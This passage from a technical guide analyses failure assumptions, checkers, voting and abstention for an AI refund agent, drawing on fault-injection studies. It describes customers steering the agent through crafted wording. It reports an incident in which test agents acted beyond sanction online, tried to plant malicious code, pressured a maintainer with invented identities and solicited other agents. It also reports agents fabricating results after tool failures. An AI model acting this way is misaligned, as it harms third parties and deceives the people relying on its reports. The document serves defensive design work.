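| One unit | Any | 2.3 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Two fail-silent units | 0.98 | 9.2 × 10⁻⁶ |
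| Two fail-silent units | 0.999 | 5.1 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Two fail-silent units | 1 | 5.2 × 10⁻⁸ |
| Four arbitrary-failure units | Any | 3.1 × 10⁻⁷ |

With perfect coverage, the two-unit design is one-sixth as likely to fail as the four-unit design and uses half the equipment. The two designs break even when 2q(1 − p) = 5q², so 1 − p = 2.5q, which gives p = 0.9994. If p is lower than that, the four-unit design is better. If p falls below about 0.5, two units are worse than one, because the second unit adds more failures by failing unsilently than it prevents.

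The coverage value 0.98 roughly matches the ratio Kopetz gives for timing failures without a detector, and 0.999 roughly matches the ratio with a guardian on the component itself. Neither value is high enough for the fail-silent design to outperform four units in this example.

A system that has to survive two failures needs even higher coverage. Three fail-silent units fail with a probability of about 3q(1 − p) + q³, and seven arbitrary-failure units with a probability of about 35q³. The two probabilities are equal at a coverage of about 0.9999994. A third fail-silent unit improves on two only if coverage is above 0.9998, so adding spares cannot make up for poor coverage.

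### The same calculation for an agent that fails often

A language-model agent fails far more often than Powell's hardware. Suppose the refund agent fails on 5% of requests, so q is now 0.05 per task. That is optimistic compared with the 22% that Advani found on retail tasks.

The shop could run three replicas on every request and take the majority result. Three are enough here if a simple and reliable voter collects all the answers. The majority fails if two or three replicas fail:

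3q²(1 − q) + q³ = 0.00725, or about 0.7% of tasks.

This assumes that the replicas fail independently. *Reasoning about the Reliability* reviews evidence on this from software diversity, where different programs do the same job. If one program fails on an input, the other is more likely than usual to fail on it too. Such systems have worked well in industry, but that experience takes years to accumulate, and experiments and models both show that engineers cannot rely on independence. Three copies of one model reading the same instructions and customer message have much more in common than two separately written programs.

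The *common-cause share*, β, is the fraction of a component's failures that strike all replicas together. With β = 0.5, all three replicas fail together on 2.5% of requests. Each also has an independent failure probability of x = 2.5%. The majority is wrong with probability

βq + (1 − βq) × [3x²(1 − x) + x³] = 0.025 + 0.975 × 0.0018 = 0.0268, or about 2.7%.

Adding replicas does not shrink the first term. Even with 21 replicas, the majority would fail on at least 2.5% of requests.

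The alternative is a single component that stops when it detects a failure. It delivers a wrong result on q(1 − c) of tasks, where c is its coverage, the share of its failures that it detects. It matches the three independent replicas at a coverage of 0.86. If half of each replica's failures are common-cause failures, a coverage of 0.46 is enough for a single agent to send out no more wrong refunds than three replicas do, with a third of the model runs.

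Powell needed a second unit because his system had to keep working after the first one stopped. The shop doesn't need a second agent because clerks can take over when the refund agent stops. The agent also needs much lower coverage to match voting, because it fails so often. Setting q(1 − c) equal to the result for independent voting gives 1 − c = 3q − 2q². At a failure probability q of 0.05, a single component needs coverage c of 0.86 to match the vote, but at Powell's q it would need 0.9993. Voting is very effective against rare, independent failures, which makes it hard to beat in an aircraft. The refund agent fails often, and its failures may not be independent.

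### Four designs and their monthly cost

The following prices are illustrative. A wrong refund costs $80, a hand-off to a clerk $6 and a model run $0.10. The shop handles 10,000 requests a month, and the agent fails on 500 of them.

The bare agent has a coverage of 0.5, near the top of the measured range for retail tasks. Adding a checker raises coverage to 0.9, but it costs $0.05 per request and wrongly stops 5% of the 9,500 correct results, which adds 475 hand-offs. Every lost majority in the voting designs counts as a wrong refund.

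| Design | Wrong refunds | Hand-offs | Runs and checks | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bare agent, coverage 0.5 | 250: $20,000 | 250: $1,500 | $1,000 | $22,500 |
| Three replicas, independent failures | 72.5: $5,800 | 0 | $3,000 | $8,800 |
| Three replicas, common-cause share 0.5 | 268: $21,440 | 0 | $3,000 | $24,440 |
| Agent with checker, coverage 0.9 | 50: $4,000 | 925: $5,550 | $1,500 | $11,050 |

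Voting is the cheapest design if failures are independent. At these prices, the checker becomes cheaper than voting once more than about 8% of failures have a common cause, and voting is the most expensive design if half of them do. The shop would therefore need good evidence that failures are independent before choosing voting.

Counting every lost majority as a wrong refund overstates the cost of voting, because the voter can pass a request to a clerk when all three replicas disagree or two refuse. If half of the lost majorities ended that way, correlated voting would cost about $14,500, which is less than the bare agent but more than the checker. The common-cause share above which the checker costs less than voting would rise to about 30%.

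The checker's false alarms matter as much as its coverage. Raising coverage by one percentage point saves $370 a month because five wrong refunds become hand-offs, but raising the false-alarm rate by one point costs $570 because clerks have to handle another 95 requests. A stricter setting that raises coverage from 0.90 to 0.95 saves $1,850 a month, but it loses money overall if it also raises the false-alarm rate from 5% to 9%.

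The ranking also depends on the cost of a wrong refund. If it were $10 instead of $80, the bare agent would cost $5,000 a month and the agent with a checker $7,550. The checker saves money only if a wrong refund costs more than about $23. A shop that sells phone cases could be right to leave out the checker.

### Could anyone steer the failures?

These costs apply only if failures are accidental. If a customer finds a wording that makes the agent pay and also gets past the checker, coverage for requests with that wording is zero. A hundred such requests would cost the shop $8,000, twice the monthly cost of accidental wrong refunds with the checker in place. Voting may not help, because all three replicas read the same message. If the wording works on all three, the common-cause share for that attack is 100%.

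The shop should assume that outsiders can steer the agent if text they write reaches the model and they gain from a wrong result. The risk is greater if they can try many times and see the outcome. Refund requests meet all of these conditions. An agent that summarises the shop's own stock figures every night meets almost none of them, unless suppliers can put text into the product database.

Waiting for evidence of an attack before choosing the failure assumption is hard. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) considers groups of language-model agents that exchange answers. It distinguishes faulty agents, which follow the protocol but make mistakes, from adversarial agents, which may do anything, and assumes that healthy agents cannot tell them apart. Similarly, the shop may be unable to tell from one wrong refund whether the cause was a mistake or an attack.

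Steering also undermines the assumption about how many components fail. According to *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026), the standard Byzantine model assumes a fixed and known number of bad agents, but an attack on language-model agents can spread from one to the next. The survey concludes that the classical guarantees do not apply to such networks. This is too broad, because the guarantees still hold whenever the number of compromised agents stays below the assumed limit. But that limit is hard to justify when one message can compromise every agent that reads it.

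The model itself may also produce harmful output without an outside attacker. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, published evidence of this in August 2026. Its *Incident Report* (2026) disclosed that agents had taken unsanctioned action on the live internet in 10 of 122 runs of a cyber security test covering seven models. AISI counted 19 such actions, 17 by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and 2 by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used invented identities to pressure the maintainer, who refused the change. AISI's investigation has found no resulting harm.

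The test conditions differed from ordinary use. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that no permitted solution existed. That mistake doesn't explain every case, because some agents behaved the same way when they had the instructions they needed. AISI cannot say how likely such behaviour is elsewhere, or whether the agents understood that their actions were real. Most of the 19 actions were also part of one sustained effort by one agent.

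The result shows that a model can produce output designed to get past a human check when nobody has asked it to deceive anyone, but it doesn't provide a failure rate for a refund agent. An engineer who rules out this kind of failure needs a reason specific to the component, such as that it has a narrow task and no access to anything outside that task.

Voting replicas may not be independent if they can reach one another, even if the engineer starts them separately. In the incident, one agent left public messages offering to collaborate with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used the accounts and files it had left behind.

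### The case for always assuming arbitrary failure

Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of embedded computers, argues that designers of safety-critical systems should not try to decide which faults are realistic. He supports this with a calculation about cars in *"Realistic" Events Happen Every Million Hours* (2014). A single electronic component suffers roughly 10 to 100 transient faults per million hours, from causes such as cosmic rays and voltage surges. About one in fifty is arbitrary, which gives 0.2 to 2 arbitrary faults per million hours.

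A million cars driven for an hour a day accumulate a million hours of driving every day. For each such component in the car, the manufacturer should therefore expect between one fault every five days and two faults a day across all the cars, even though a driver might see one such fault in a lifetime and an engineer might dismiss it as impossible.

The same reasoning applies to software that many companies share. If a particular refund error occurs once in a million requests, one shop with 10,000 requests a month would see it about once in eight years. A supplier serving 1,000 such shops would see it ten times a month.

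Koopman also points out that nobody can list every way a complex chip might fail. He cites automotive guidance that, for this reason, tells designers to consider faults at the level of the whole module. A language model accepts any text and can produce any text, so a complete list of its failures is even less plausible. According to *NASA Contractor Report 4527*, which covers fault-tolerant systems generally, a detailed fault model gets the most resilience from a given amount of redundancy, but a failure mode the designers overlooked can defeat the system in operation. Providing for many separate modes also complicates the design, which can introduce new faults.

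In a companion essay, *Safety Critical Systems Can't Have Single Points of Failure* (2014), Koopman, like Kopetz, insists on keeping a monitor separate from what it monitors. He also warns against redundant parts that can fail from the same cause, such as two aircraft engines that depend on one fuel pump.

Koopman's argument is convincing for systems that can kill people, which is where he applies it. It is less clear that a shop should pay for the same protection against an $80 loss. Assuming that one component can fail arbitrarily also leaves open how many components may fail together. Adding two more copies of the same model does not protect against the faults that all three share.

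### The case for enforcing fail-silence

An engineer can also design a component to be fail-silent. Kopetz notes that tolerating k failures takes k + 1 units if the units are fail-silent and 3k + 1 if they can fail arbitrarily. His fault-injection results suggest that an independent guardian can provide the necessary coverage, at least for timing failures.

For the refund agent, adding a checker that raises coverage from 0.5 to 0.9 halves the monthly cost, even with hundreds of false alarms. The checker only has to catch most wrong refunds, which is often easier than preventing them, and the shop does not have to understand why the model fails. For example, comparing the refund amount with the order record takes a few lines of code.

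Railway engineers use the same approach in safety-critical systems. Powell describes PADRE, a 1990s railway automation project whose designers assumed that its computers fail only by crashing. The two computers check their own calculations, and a fail-safe relay can exclude one of them.

Naming a failure assumption does not enforce it. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) describes a system that runs several language-model agents on each step and takes the majority answer. It treats model errors as "crash faults (incorrect but not adversarial)" to justify using 2f + 1 agents instead of 3f + 1, where f is the number of failures. But an incorrect answer is not a crash, because the system still receives it and might act on it. With 2f + 1 agents, the correct answers can outvote the wrong ones if the voter works and no more than f agents are wrong. Calling the errors crashes does not ensure the second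 condition, which fails whenever most of the agents make the same mistake.

Kopetz also recommends planning for the case where the assumption is false. He separates the faults that a system must tolerate without losing any essential service from rare events beyond them, such as a disturbance that disables several computers at once. Designers prepare a "never-give-up" strategy for these rare events. The shop's equivalent could be a rule that stops the agent and sends all requests to clerks if refunds in an hour exceed three times the usual number.

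The weakness of this position is that a checker can't verify everything. It can compare a payment with an order, but it has no record showing whether a vase arrived broken. It may also fail against someone who studies how it works.

### The case for a different assumption in each part

Several of the systems Powell describes use more than one failure assumption. In GUARDS, an architecture for spacecraft, railways and nuclear propulsion, the assumption depends on the number of units. With four units, GUARDS permits arbitrary failures. With three, it still permits them but requires authenticated messages. With two, it assumes that units fail only by crashing and relies on self-checking to make this true.

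Delta-4 instead makes different failure assumptions for its host computers and their network controllers. MAFTIA, a later project on surviving intrusions over the Internet, takes this division further. *Intrusion-Tolerant Middleware* (Veríssimo, Neves and colleagues, 2004) sets out its approach, and Powell summarises its failure model. The hosts may behave arbitrarily, within the limits that cryptography places on their messages, and the design assumes nothing about how long those messages take. A small self-checking, tamperproof unit sits alongside the hosts and has its own reserved channel. The designers assume that this unit fails only by crashing and that its channel delivers messages on time.

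In both projects, the restrictive assumption applies to a small part built to satisfy it, while the large, exposed part may fail in any way. This division suits an AI component. The shop cannot show that a model with billions of parameters is fail-silent, and the measurements suggest it is not. It has a better chance of showing that the short program enforcing the refund limits at the payment service is fail-silent, because engineers can read all of it and test it on every relevant combination of inputs.

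The three approaches also complement each other under a mixed assumption. If the limits on payments reduce the average cost of a wrong refund from $80 to $40, the bare agent costs $12,500 a month and the agent with a checker costs $9,050. The limits protect against both attackers and accidents, whereas the checker mainly reduces accidents.

The drawback is that the shop's protection now depends on a few trusted parts. If a developer exempts VIP customers from the payment limits, the assumption about the model does not protect the shop. The trusted program also cannot stop a refund that is within the limits but undeserved. Even so, this is the most defensible position for an agent that reads text from strangers and can move money. The shop makes no claim about the model that it cannot support, and it needs far less equipment than it would to replicate everything.

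### Decision table

The rows run from least to most demanding. If more than one row applies, the one furthest down the table should determine the failure assumption. The refund agent belongs in the last row because customers write the text it reads and gain from its mistakes.

| Situation | Failure assumption | Design | Example from the shop |
|---|---|---|---|
| A wrong result costs little more than a missing one | Arbitrary failure, with the losses accepted | Bare component and occasional spot checks | Sorting requests by product type |
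| A wrong result costs much more, a separate checker reaches the break-even coverage, and somebody can take over | Fail-silent, enforced by the checker | One component, a checker and a clerk | Refund amounts that the order record can confirm |
| The same, but nobody can take over in time | Fail-silent, enforced by a checker on each component | Two checked components, one of them a spare | Automatic refunds at night with a one-minute deadline |
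| No checker can recognise a wrong result, and the measured common-cause share is low | Arbitrary failure in a minority of replicas | Several replicas and a vote | Judging damage from the shop's own inspection photos |
| Nobody has measured coverage on the actual work | Arbitrary failure | Strict limits on effects until the measurement is complete | The first weeks after a change of model |
| An outsider or the model could steer the failures | Arbitrary failure in all replicas at once; fail-silent only for the small parts that enforce the limits | Containment first, then a checker to reduce accidental errors | Refunds based on a customer's message |

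## Making a component stop instead of answering wrongly

A checker can make an AI component fail-silent only if it runs before the component's results take effect. A check that runs after a payment can report a wrong refund but can't prevent it, so the refund agent has to propose refunds instead of issuing them. It writes down an order number, an amount and a reason, and a separate program calls the payment service if the proposal passes the check.

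The checks in this table run from cheapest to most expensive.

| Check | Example from the shop | Catches | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time limit and format check | The proposal arrives within a minute and contains a valid order number and amount | Crashes, missing or late answers, malformed output | Any well-formed wrong answer |
| Check against records | The order belongs to this customer, and nobody has refunded it yet | Results that contradict the database | Facts that no record holds, rules that nobody wrote into the check |
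| Recomputation | Code adds up the prices of the returned items and compares the sum with the proposed amount | Wrong arithmetic, invented figures | Errors in the data that both calculations use |
| Abstention threshold | The agent hands over any request on which its confidence is low | Mistakes on cases where the model is unsure | Confident mistakes |
| Second model | Another model reads the conversation and the proposal | Answers to the wrong question, misread messages | Mistakes that both models make, and claims it has no evidence to judge |

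### Time limits and format checks

These checks take a few lines of code, but they miss many of an agent's failures. Reddy, Challaram and Basu (2026), in *Reason Less, Verify More*, ran an agent on the airline tasks of tau2-bench, where the tools carry out any well-formed request even if the airline's policy forbids it. In 78% of the failures they observed, the database ended in the wrong state and no tool had reported an error.

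Format checks are more useful on the agent's requests to its tools. In *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures*, Dip, Ouyang and Motlhabi (2026) sent searches with a misnamed filter to 15 public research databases. Ten of them ignored the filter and returned an ordinary-looking count of all records. The chemistry database ChEMBL reported 2,921,148 matches instead of the correct 4,225.

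Agents that worked from documentation with one wrong filter name reported a wrong count in 89.8% of runs. Dip and colleagues then had the surrounding code reject any filter name missing from the database's published list. Wrong answers fell to 21.0%, and correct answers rose from 3.5% to 70.8% because the agent could now correct its request. The same check did not help when the documentation gave a valid filter name but the wrong date format, and all of the answers in that test were wrong.

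### Checks against records

Reddy and colleagues wrote four small functions, which they call gates. Before the agent changes a booking, a gate compares the proposed change with the database and allows or rejects it. The gates raised the success rate of GPT-4o-mini, an older, cheap model, from 29.6% to 42.0%, and a larger set of new runs showed almost the same gain. GPT-5.2 improved from 61.2% to 71.6%, but that result comes from only five runs per task and was not replicated.

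In one task, the customer lies to get a cancellation that the policy forbids. The agent handled it correctly in 16 of 16 runs with the gates and in at most 1 of 16 without them. The gate reads the booking directly, so the customer's story doesn't affect its result. Likewise, a customer who claims that the parcel arrived yesterday can't change the result of a refund check that reads the delivery date from the order record.

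A gate can also block correct actions. Reddy and colleagues compared each rejection with the correct course of action. All 161 of the cancellation gate's rejections were right, but only 2 of the baggage gate's 42 were, and the agent's success rate rose when they removed the baggage gate. Gates did not help on retail tasks, because the retail tools already refuse many forbidden changes. The shop should therefore find out which rules its payment service enforces before it writes its own.

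If one of these gates crashes, the system lets the agent's action through. Reddy and colleagues chose this to avoid needless stops, but a fail-silent component needs to treat a crashed check as a failed one.

Someone has to write the rules and keep them up to date. In *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026), a language model translates a written policy into rules once, and ordinary code then enforces them. On retail tasks, the share of database changes that broke the policy fell from 30.8% to 6.9%. The agent still made 582 changes, compared with 611 before, so the rules did not work simply by blocking all changes.

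The translation of policy into rules needs checking too. One policy clause told the agent to authenticate the user before any action. The model turned it into a rule that also blocked the two lookups needed for authentication, so no conversation could start. Yu and colleagues test the rules automatically to catch such errors, and they also replay them on recorded conversations. During development, the replay exposed a rule that refused 95.9% of the calls it governed in successful runs. The shop could replay a new rule on last month's refunds before switching it on.

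### Recomputation and fail-bounded behaviour

Checking a result can take much less computation than producing it. Hardware engineers have long used this difference to check matrix multiplication. The program adds a row and a column of sums to the matrices before it multiplies them. Afterwards, the extra row and column should match the sums of the result. If they don't, the program reports an error and returns no result.

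In *Robust Assertions and Fail-Bounded Behavior*, Prata, Rela and colleagues measured how well this works by flipping single bits at random in a running computer. They call such a check an *assertion*, meaning a condition the output must satisfy. The sums never match exactly because computers round decimal numbers, so the assertion allows a tolerance of 10⁻⁸. The coverage figures here are calculated from their counts, with every wrong output classed as unsignalled, however small the error.

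| Version | Injected faults | Correct output | No output | Wrong, within tolerance | Wrong, outside tolerance | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No assertions | 2,809 | 45.7% | 23.8% | 4.6% | 25.9% | 44% |
| Standard assertions | 8,645 | 43.0% | 53.6% | 1.6% | 1.8% | 94% |
| Robust assertions | 9,768 | 45.6% | 52.9% | 1.5% | 0% | 97% |

The standard version still let through large errors after 1.8% of the faults. Some faults corrupted the data before the program computed the sums or after it checked them. Others made the program skip the check. The robust version protects the data from input to output and runs the check twice. It also attaches a code number to the result. This number is correct only if both checks ran, so whoever reads the file can reject an unchecked result.

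The shop could copy this by having its checker sign each approved refund. If the payment service accepts only a signed order number and amount, nobody can skip the check or change the amount afterwards.

Prata and colleagues call a system *fail-bounded* if it delivers a correct result, no result, or a wrong result whose error stays within a limit set by assertions that are certain to run. Such a system isn't fail-silent, but they consider it "a large exaggeration" to call its failures Byzantine, because even its wrong results have passed the assertions and so are not arbitrary. Setting the limit to zero would make the system fail-silent, and removing the limit would make its values arbitrary.

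Suppose a check that always runs limits each refund to what the customer paid. The agent can then wrongly refund $18 on an $18 order, but never $180. This is a weaker claim than fail-silence, but much easier to support. It doesn't cover how often the agent pays wrongly, or whether the customer and the case record receive the same answer. Prata and colleagues studied random hardware faults, whereas an attacker can aim for the most expensive error within the limit every time. The arbitrary-output assumption therefore still fits the language model itself, even if the checked component is fail-bounded.

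### Abstention thresholds

A component can also stop because it is unsure. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces this idea to Chow, who in 1970 derived the best rules for balancing errors against rejected cases. Usually, the component gives each result an uncertainty score and withholds any result that scores above a threshold.

Research on abstention, such as *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026), uses "coverage" for the share of requests that get an answer. This differs from the coverage of a failure assumption, so "answer rate" is a safer name for that share.

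In the cost comparison, the bare refund agent has 250 signalled failures and 250 wrong results in 10,000 requests. Suppose the shop adds a threshold that stops 850 of the 9,750 results the agent would otherwise deliver.

| | Delivered | Stopped | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct results | 8,800 | 700 | 9,500 |
| Wrong results | 100 | 150 | 250 |
| All results | 8,900 | 850 | 9,750 |

The share of delivered results that are wrong falls from 2.6% to 1.1%, and the agent's coverage rises from 50% to 80%. The threshold also causes 700 needless stops. If a wrong refund costs $80 and a hand-off costs $6, the threshold prevents $12,000 of losses and costs $5,100 in clerks' time.

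The shop can use the same prices to set the threshold. A stop costs $6 and saves $80 if the result was wrong, so it saves money on average when the chance of a wrong result exceeds 6/80, or 7.5%. In the example, 17.6% of the stopped results were wrong, so those stops saved money overall. Whether a stricter threshold would also save money depends on the extra results it would stop. If 10 of 400 extra results are wrong, stopping them costs $2,400 and saves only $800.

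To set the threshold, the shop needs a sample of requests with known outcomes. *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (2026) describes a method that estimates the error rate among accepted answers at each threshold, adds a margin for chance, and picks the most permissive threshold that meets the target. The margin matters in small samples because if 3 of 300 accepted results are wrong, the observed rate is 1%, but the true rate could easily be 2.5%. The guarantee requires future requests to resemble the sample, so it does not cover a new kind of attack.

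How well any threshold works depends on how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) compares several scores, including one in which the model checks its own answer. On a science test, the small model Qwen-7B answered only the 80% of questions with the best scores. It got 36.9% of those wrong when the score was the average probability of the words in each answer, and 27.1% wrong when it used self-checking. On a test of common misconceptions, self-checking helped less, and a simpler probability score beat it.

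A method can look accurate just because it declines more questions. *Strong yet Controllable LLM Abstention without Learning to Abstain* (2026) therefore compares error rates at the same answer rate, and the shop should do the same when choosing between scores.

### A second model as the checker

Some judgements require interpreting text, such as whether a message describes a broken vase or a change of mind. The shop can ask another model, but this is slow. Yu and colleagues rebuilt a system in which a model reads the whole conversation before every database change, and found that this check added 74% to the average running time. Advani's judge models also missed most false successes when they had only a transcript.

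Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (*When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, 2026) first tried a monitor that asked a model whether the agent's final answer was fabricated. The monitor rejected 118 answers, including 46 that were wrong and 39 that were correct. The model had to judge answers it had no way to check. The researchers replaced this question with narrower checks, most of them in code, and tested the new monitor on agents whose tools they had deliberately broken.

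### The Carnegie Mellon fault-injection study

The test environment has real files, databases, a command line and a local web server. Each of its 30 tasks takes several steps, has a known answer and offers another route to that answer if one tool fails. Kaynar and colleagues ran four agents, based on Llama-3.1-8B, Llama-3.1-70B, DeepSeek-V4 and Claude Haiku 4.5, with nine types of fault, for a total of 2,100 faulted runs. A separate model compared each final answer with the known one, which is much easier than spotting fabrication without a known answer.

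The agents recovered and gave the correct answer in 45.6% of runs. In 37.1% they failed honestly, by reporting a problem or giving no result. In the remaining 17.3% they fabricated, by stating a wrong or unsupported value as fact. The coverage was therefore 37.1 / (37.1 + 17.3), or 68%, but it varied greatly with the fault.

| Fault | Correct | Honest failure | Fabrication | Coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
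| Partial data | 39.5% | 22.2% | 38.3% | 37% |
| Malformed output | 55.6% | 28.1% | 16.4% | 63% |
| Permission denied | 6.6% | 78.1% | 15.3% | 84% |
| Timeout | 60.0% | 25.3% | 14.7% | 63% |
| Network error | 58.3% | 27.8% | 13.9% | 67% |
| Login required | 33.3% | 53.4% | 13.2% | 80% |
| Program ends with an error | 55.6% | 33.3% | 11.1% | 75% |
| Not found | 58.6% | 30.3% | 11.1% | 73% |
| Database locked | 55.3% | 38.6% | 6.1% | 86% |

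An agent can easily mistake half a table for the whole, but a denial is hard to mistake for data. In one run, the agent received half of the rows, added them up, and reported total revenue of $32,000 instead of $48,750. When a fault returned partial or malformed data, the agents repeated the call at most once in 91% of runs, and 27.8% of those runs ended in fabrication. Kaynar and colleagues call this *silent ingestion*, because the agent accepts the faulty data at first sight and builds on it.

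Fabrication varied more with the fault type than with the model, but the models differed too. DeepSeek-V4 was correct in 67.6% of runs and Claude Haiku 4.5 in 62.9%, but their coverage was 83% and 49%, so Claude Haiku fabricated more than three times as often. An instruction never to invent a value reduced fabrication across all four agents from 17.3% to 13.7%. It did not help with partial data, where an agent that fails to detect the gap has no reason to apply the instruction.

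The new monitor watches the agent's steps after an error appears and then examines the final answer:

1. Code searches the tool outputs for the main values in the answer and rejects it if none of them appears.
2. If the answer contains no value to check, the agent has to restate its result.
3. Code recomputes sums, averages and counts from the retrieved rows. This happens before any rejection under step 1, since a correct total may appear in no tool output.
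4. A model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, decides only whether the answer addresses a different question from the one in the task.

With the monitor, correct recovery rose from 45.6% to 56.3%, fabrication fell by more than a third, to 10.8%, and honest failure fell to 33.0%. The increase in coverage, from 68% to 75%, looks small because the monitor also turned many failures into correct answers.

The code did better than the original question because it compares the answer with evidence. A number either appears in the tool outputs or it doesn't, so the check doesn't require judging whether the answer is true. The model's narrow question in step 4 also helped. Without it, fabrication was 13.4% and coverage was 70%.

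Partial data remained the main weakness, with fabrication falling only from 38.3% to 32.1%. The monitor acts after an error, and a shortened table doesn't produce one, so it never acted in 224 of 324 such runs. Recomputing a total from the same incomplete rows also confirms the wrong total, so a check needs a figure from another source. For example, if an order has three items and the database returns two, the shop's checker can compare the sum of their prices with the total the customer paid.

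Kaynar and colleagues planned a fault for every run, so these percentages are not everyday failure rates. The gain in correct answers also depends on the alternative route built into each task. The monitor does not make the agent fail-silent, because the agent can revise a rejected answer and resubmit it. The shop would need another rule that sends a second rejected proposal to a clerk.

### Warning the agent or withholding the result

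Dip and colleagues tested what happens when the agent is told that a result is wrong but can still use it. Their system, SilentGuard, runs in the *harness*, the code that carries out the agent's tool calls. It looks for wrong results that raise no error by sending the database extra queries whose answers must be consistent with each other.

Suppose the refund agent queries a database for how many of a customer's 12 earlier refunds were for damaged goods. The count for damaged goods plus the count for all other reasons must equal 12. If the database ignores the reason, it returns 12 for both queries, and the total is 24. The harness can then detect that the count is unreliable, but it can't determine the correct one.

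The main test used 36 counting tasks, seven open-weight models and six types of fault. Each fault persisted however often the agent asked. The harness repeated any query whose result failed the check. If the result failed again, Dip and colleagues either showed it to the agent with a warning or removed the number.

| Response to a failed check | Wrong answer | No count given | Correct answer | Coverage |
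|---|---|---|---|---|
| No check | 74.0% | 9.6% | 16.4% | 11% |
| Warning | 70.1% | 15.9% | 14.1% | 18% |
| Warning, with permission to say "cannot be determined" | 18.2% | 76.8% | 5.0% | 81% |
| Result withheld | 1.7% | 95.8% | 2.4% | 98% |

The agents did respond to the warning. In a related test, their stated confidence fell from 1.00 to 0.43 and 40% of the wrong answers mentioned the warning, but they still gave the number. Permission to abstain greatly reduced wrong answers, although their share ranged from 0% to 59% depending on the model. When the harness withheld the result, no model gave wrong answers in more than 3.7% of runs. When there was no fault, accuracy was 84.9% with or without SilentGuard.

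Newer models were not consistently better at heeding warnings. GPT-5.6 Sol's rate of wrong answers fell from 89.4% without a check to 11.3% with a warning, but GPT-5.6 Luna's rose from 59.0% to 63.2%. Withholding the result kept the rate at or below 1.4% for all three GPT-5.6 models tested. When Dip and colleagues told these models to run the consistency check themselves, the models gave few wrong answers, but their accuracy on fault-free tasks fell from 92.1% to 20.4%.

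Blocking wrong answers requires good evidence. When a judge model was given only the request and the response, 70.8% of answers were still wrong, even when the harness enforced its verdict. When the same judge was given the results of the extra queries, 6.1% were wrong if the harness enforced the verdict and 71.2% if the agent could ignore it.

Kaynar and colleagues got better results from telling an agent to correct itself. Their tasks usually offered another way to find the answer, and their monitor required a revision. In the SilentGuard test, the database kept returning the wrong count, so the agent could usually do no better than report that the count was unknown. Advice may be enough if the agent can still find the right answer, but otherwise withholding an answer is safer.

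SilentGuard answers fewer requests in exchange for this safety. If a quarter of requests encounter a fault, an unguarded agent answers 90% of all requests and gets 24.6% of those answers wrong, while SilentGuard answers 67% and gets 3.3% of those wrong. Over 10,000 requests, that means about 2,000 fewer wrong answers and 2,300 more stops. SilentGuard worked less well on six fault types that Dip and colleagues wrote after finishing it, where wrong answers fell from 61.1% to 24.5% and correct ones from 38.9% to 19.0%.

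### What happens after a stop

Retrying suits failures that pass quickly, such as a locked database or a dropped connection. If half of such faults clear at each attempt, as they did by design in the Carnegie Mellon environment, two retries resolve three quarters of them. Retrying a call that was denied permission wastes time. Dip and colleagues tried sending every call twice on ToolMaze, a benchmark of multi-step tasks. The success rate rose from 39.9% to 60.4% when the fault affected only the first call, but only from 25.6% to 27.0% when it affected every call.

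The same retries repeated a booking, payment or message an average of 2.36 times per run. The shop can safely repeat a database lookup, but it should give every refund a fixed identifier so that the payment service pays it only once.

Repeated attempts also weaken a checker. Suppose the agent always gets a particular request wrong, and the checker misses 10% of its wrong proposals at random. After three attempts, the chance that one gets through is 1 − 0.9³, or 27%. A version of SilentGuard that left the rejected count visible had this problem, with 8.8% wrong answers compared with 1.7%. In about half of those cases, the agent kept trying other queries until one passed.

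Another provider can take over during an outage, but sending it the cases that the first agent failed on is riskier. The checked refund agent stops 925 requests a month (450 failures and 475 false alarms), which clerks handle for $5,550. Suppose a second model gets half of the 450 failed requests wrong and signals half of its own failures. It would issue about 112 wrong refunds, and the total cost would be about $9,800. If its proposals went through the same checker and the checker worked equally well on them, the total would be about $3,400.

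A simpler program can handle a narrow group of requests without any model. For example, it could refund an order in full if the warehouse has scanned the parcel back in and the order hasn't already been refunded. It would pass everything else to a clerk. Its rules are few enough for engineers to test thoroughly, and it keeps working when every model provider is down.

A clerk needs to know which check failed and whether any money has moved. The shop also needs enough clerks to handle the 925 stops, about 31 a day. If the agent is down for a whole day, about 330 requests arrive at once, and the shop may have to let them wait and tell customers about the delay.

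A fallback can hide the stop that triggered it. Dip and colleagues tested an automatic repair that replaced a suspect count with one obtained by another route. It performed well on the faults they had designed it for, giving 57.3% correct answers and 3.0% wrong ones. On the six new fault types, it gave 102 wrong answers in 216 tasks, including 49 repairs it had marked as verified. The shop should record every stop and label every result that came from a fallback. Otherwise its refund agent could stop on every request for a week while the monthly report shows normal service.

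The next agent in the chain may also invent the missing result. If the refund agent returns an empty field, an agent that writes to customers might promise that the money is on its way. *Fabrication After Tool Failure* (2026) reports that such inventions depend most on whether the failure is signalled. None of the nine production agent frameworks it examines specifies what a model should do when a tool fails.

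The form of the failure signal also affects how often agents fabricate. Kaynar and colleagues kept the point of failure the same and changed only what the agent received. Agents fabricated in 35.2% of runs after partial data, but in 16.0% after an explicit denial. The shop should therefore replace a withheld refund proposal with a clear notice of failure and leave no fragments of it behind. Since 16.0% is still high, ordinary code should also block any message that promises a refund without a payment record.

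A checker can miss the same errors as the component it checks. Developers who left the rule on clearance items out of the agent's instructions may also leave it out of the checker. If the agent misreads an order total, a checker that takes the total from the agent's summary will approve the wrong refund. Even a fresh database query doesn't help if the database is consistently wrong. Dip and colleagues built a database whose false answers agreed with one another, and their full check caught at most 2.8% of them. The shop can reduce these shared errors by having someone else write the checker's rules from the original policy and by comparing refunds with the payment provider's own records.

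## Outvoting wrong output with several replicas

A checker can't verify a claim about a chipped vase, because no record shows who chipped it. The shop could instead give the request to several replicas and act on the answer that most of them return. The number of replicas it needs depends on how they fail and on who counts the votes.

### How many replicas the shop needs

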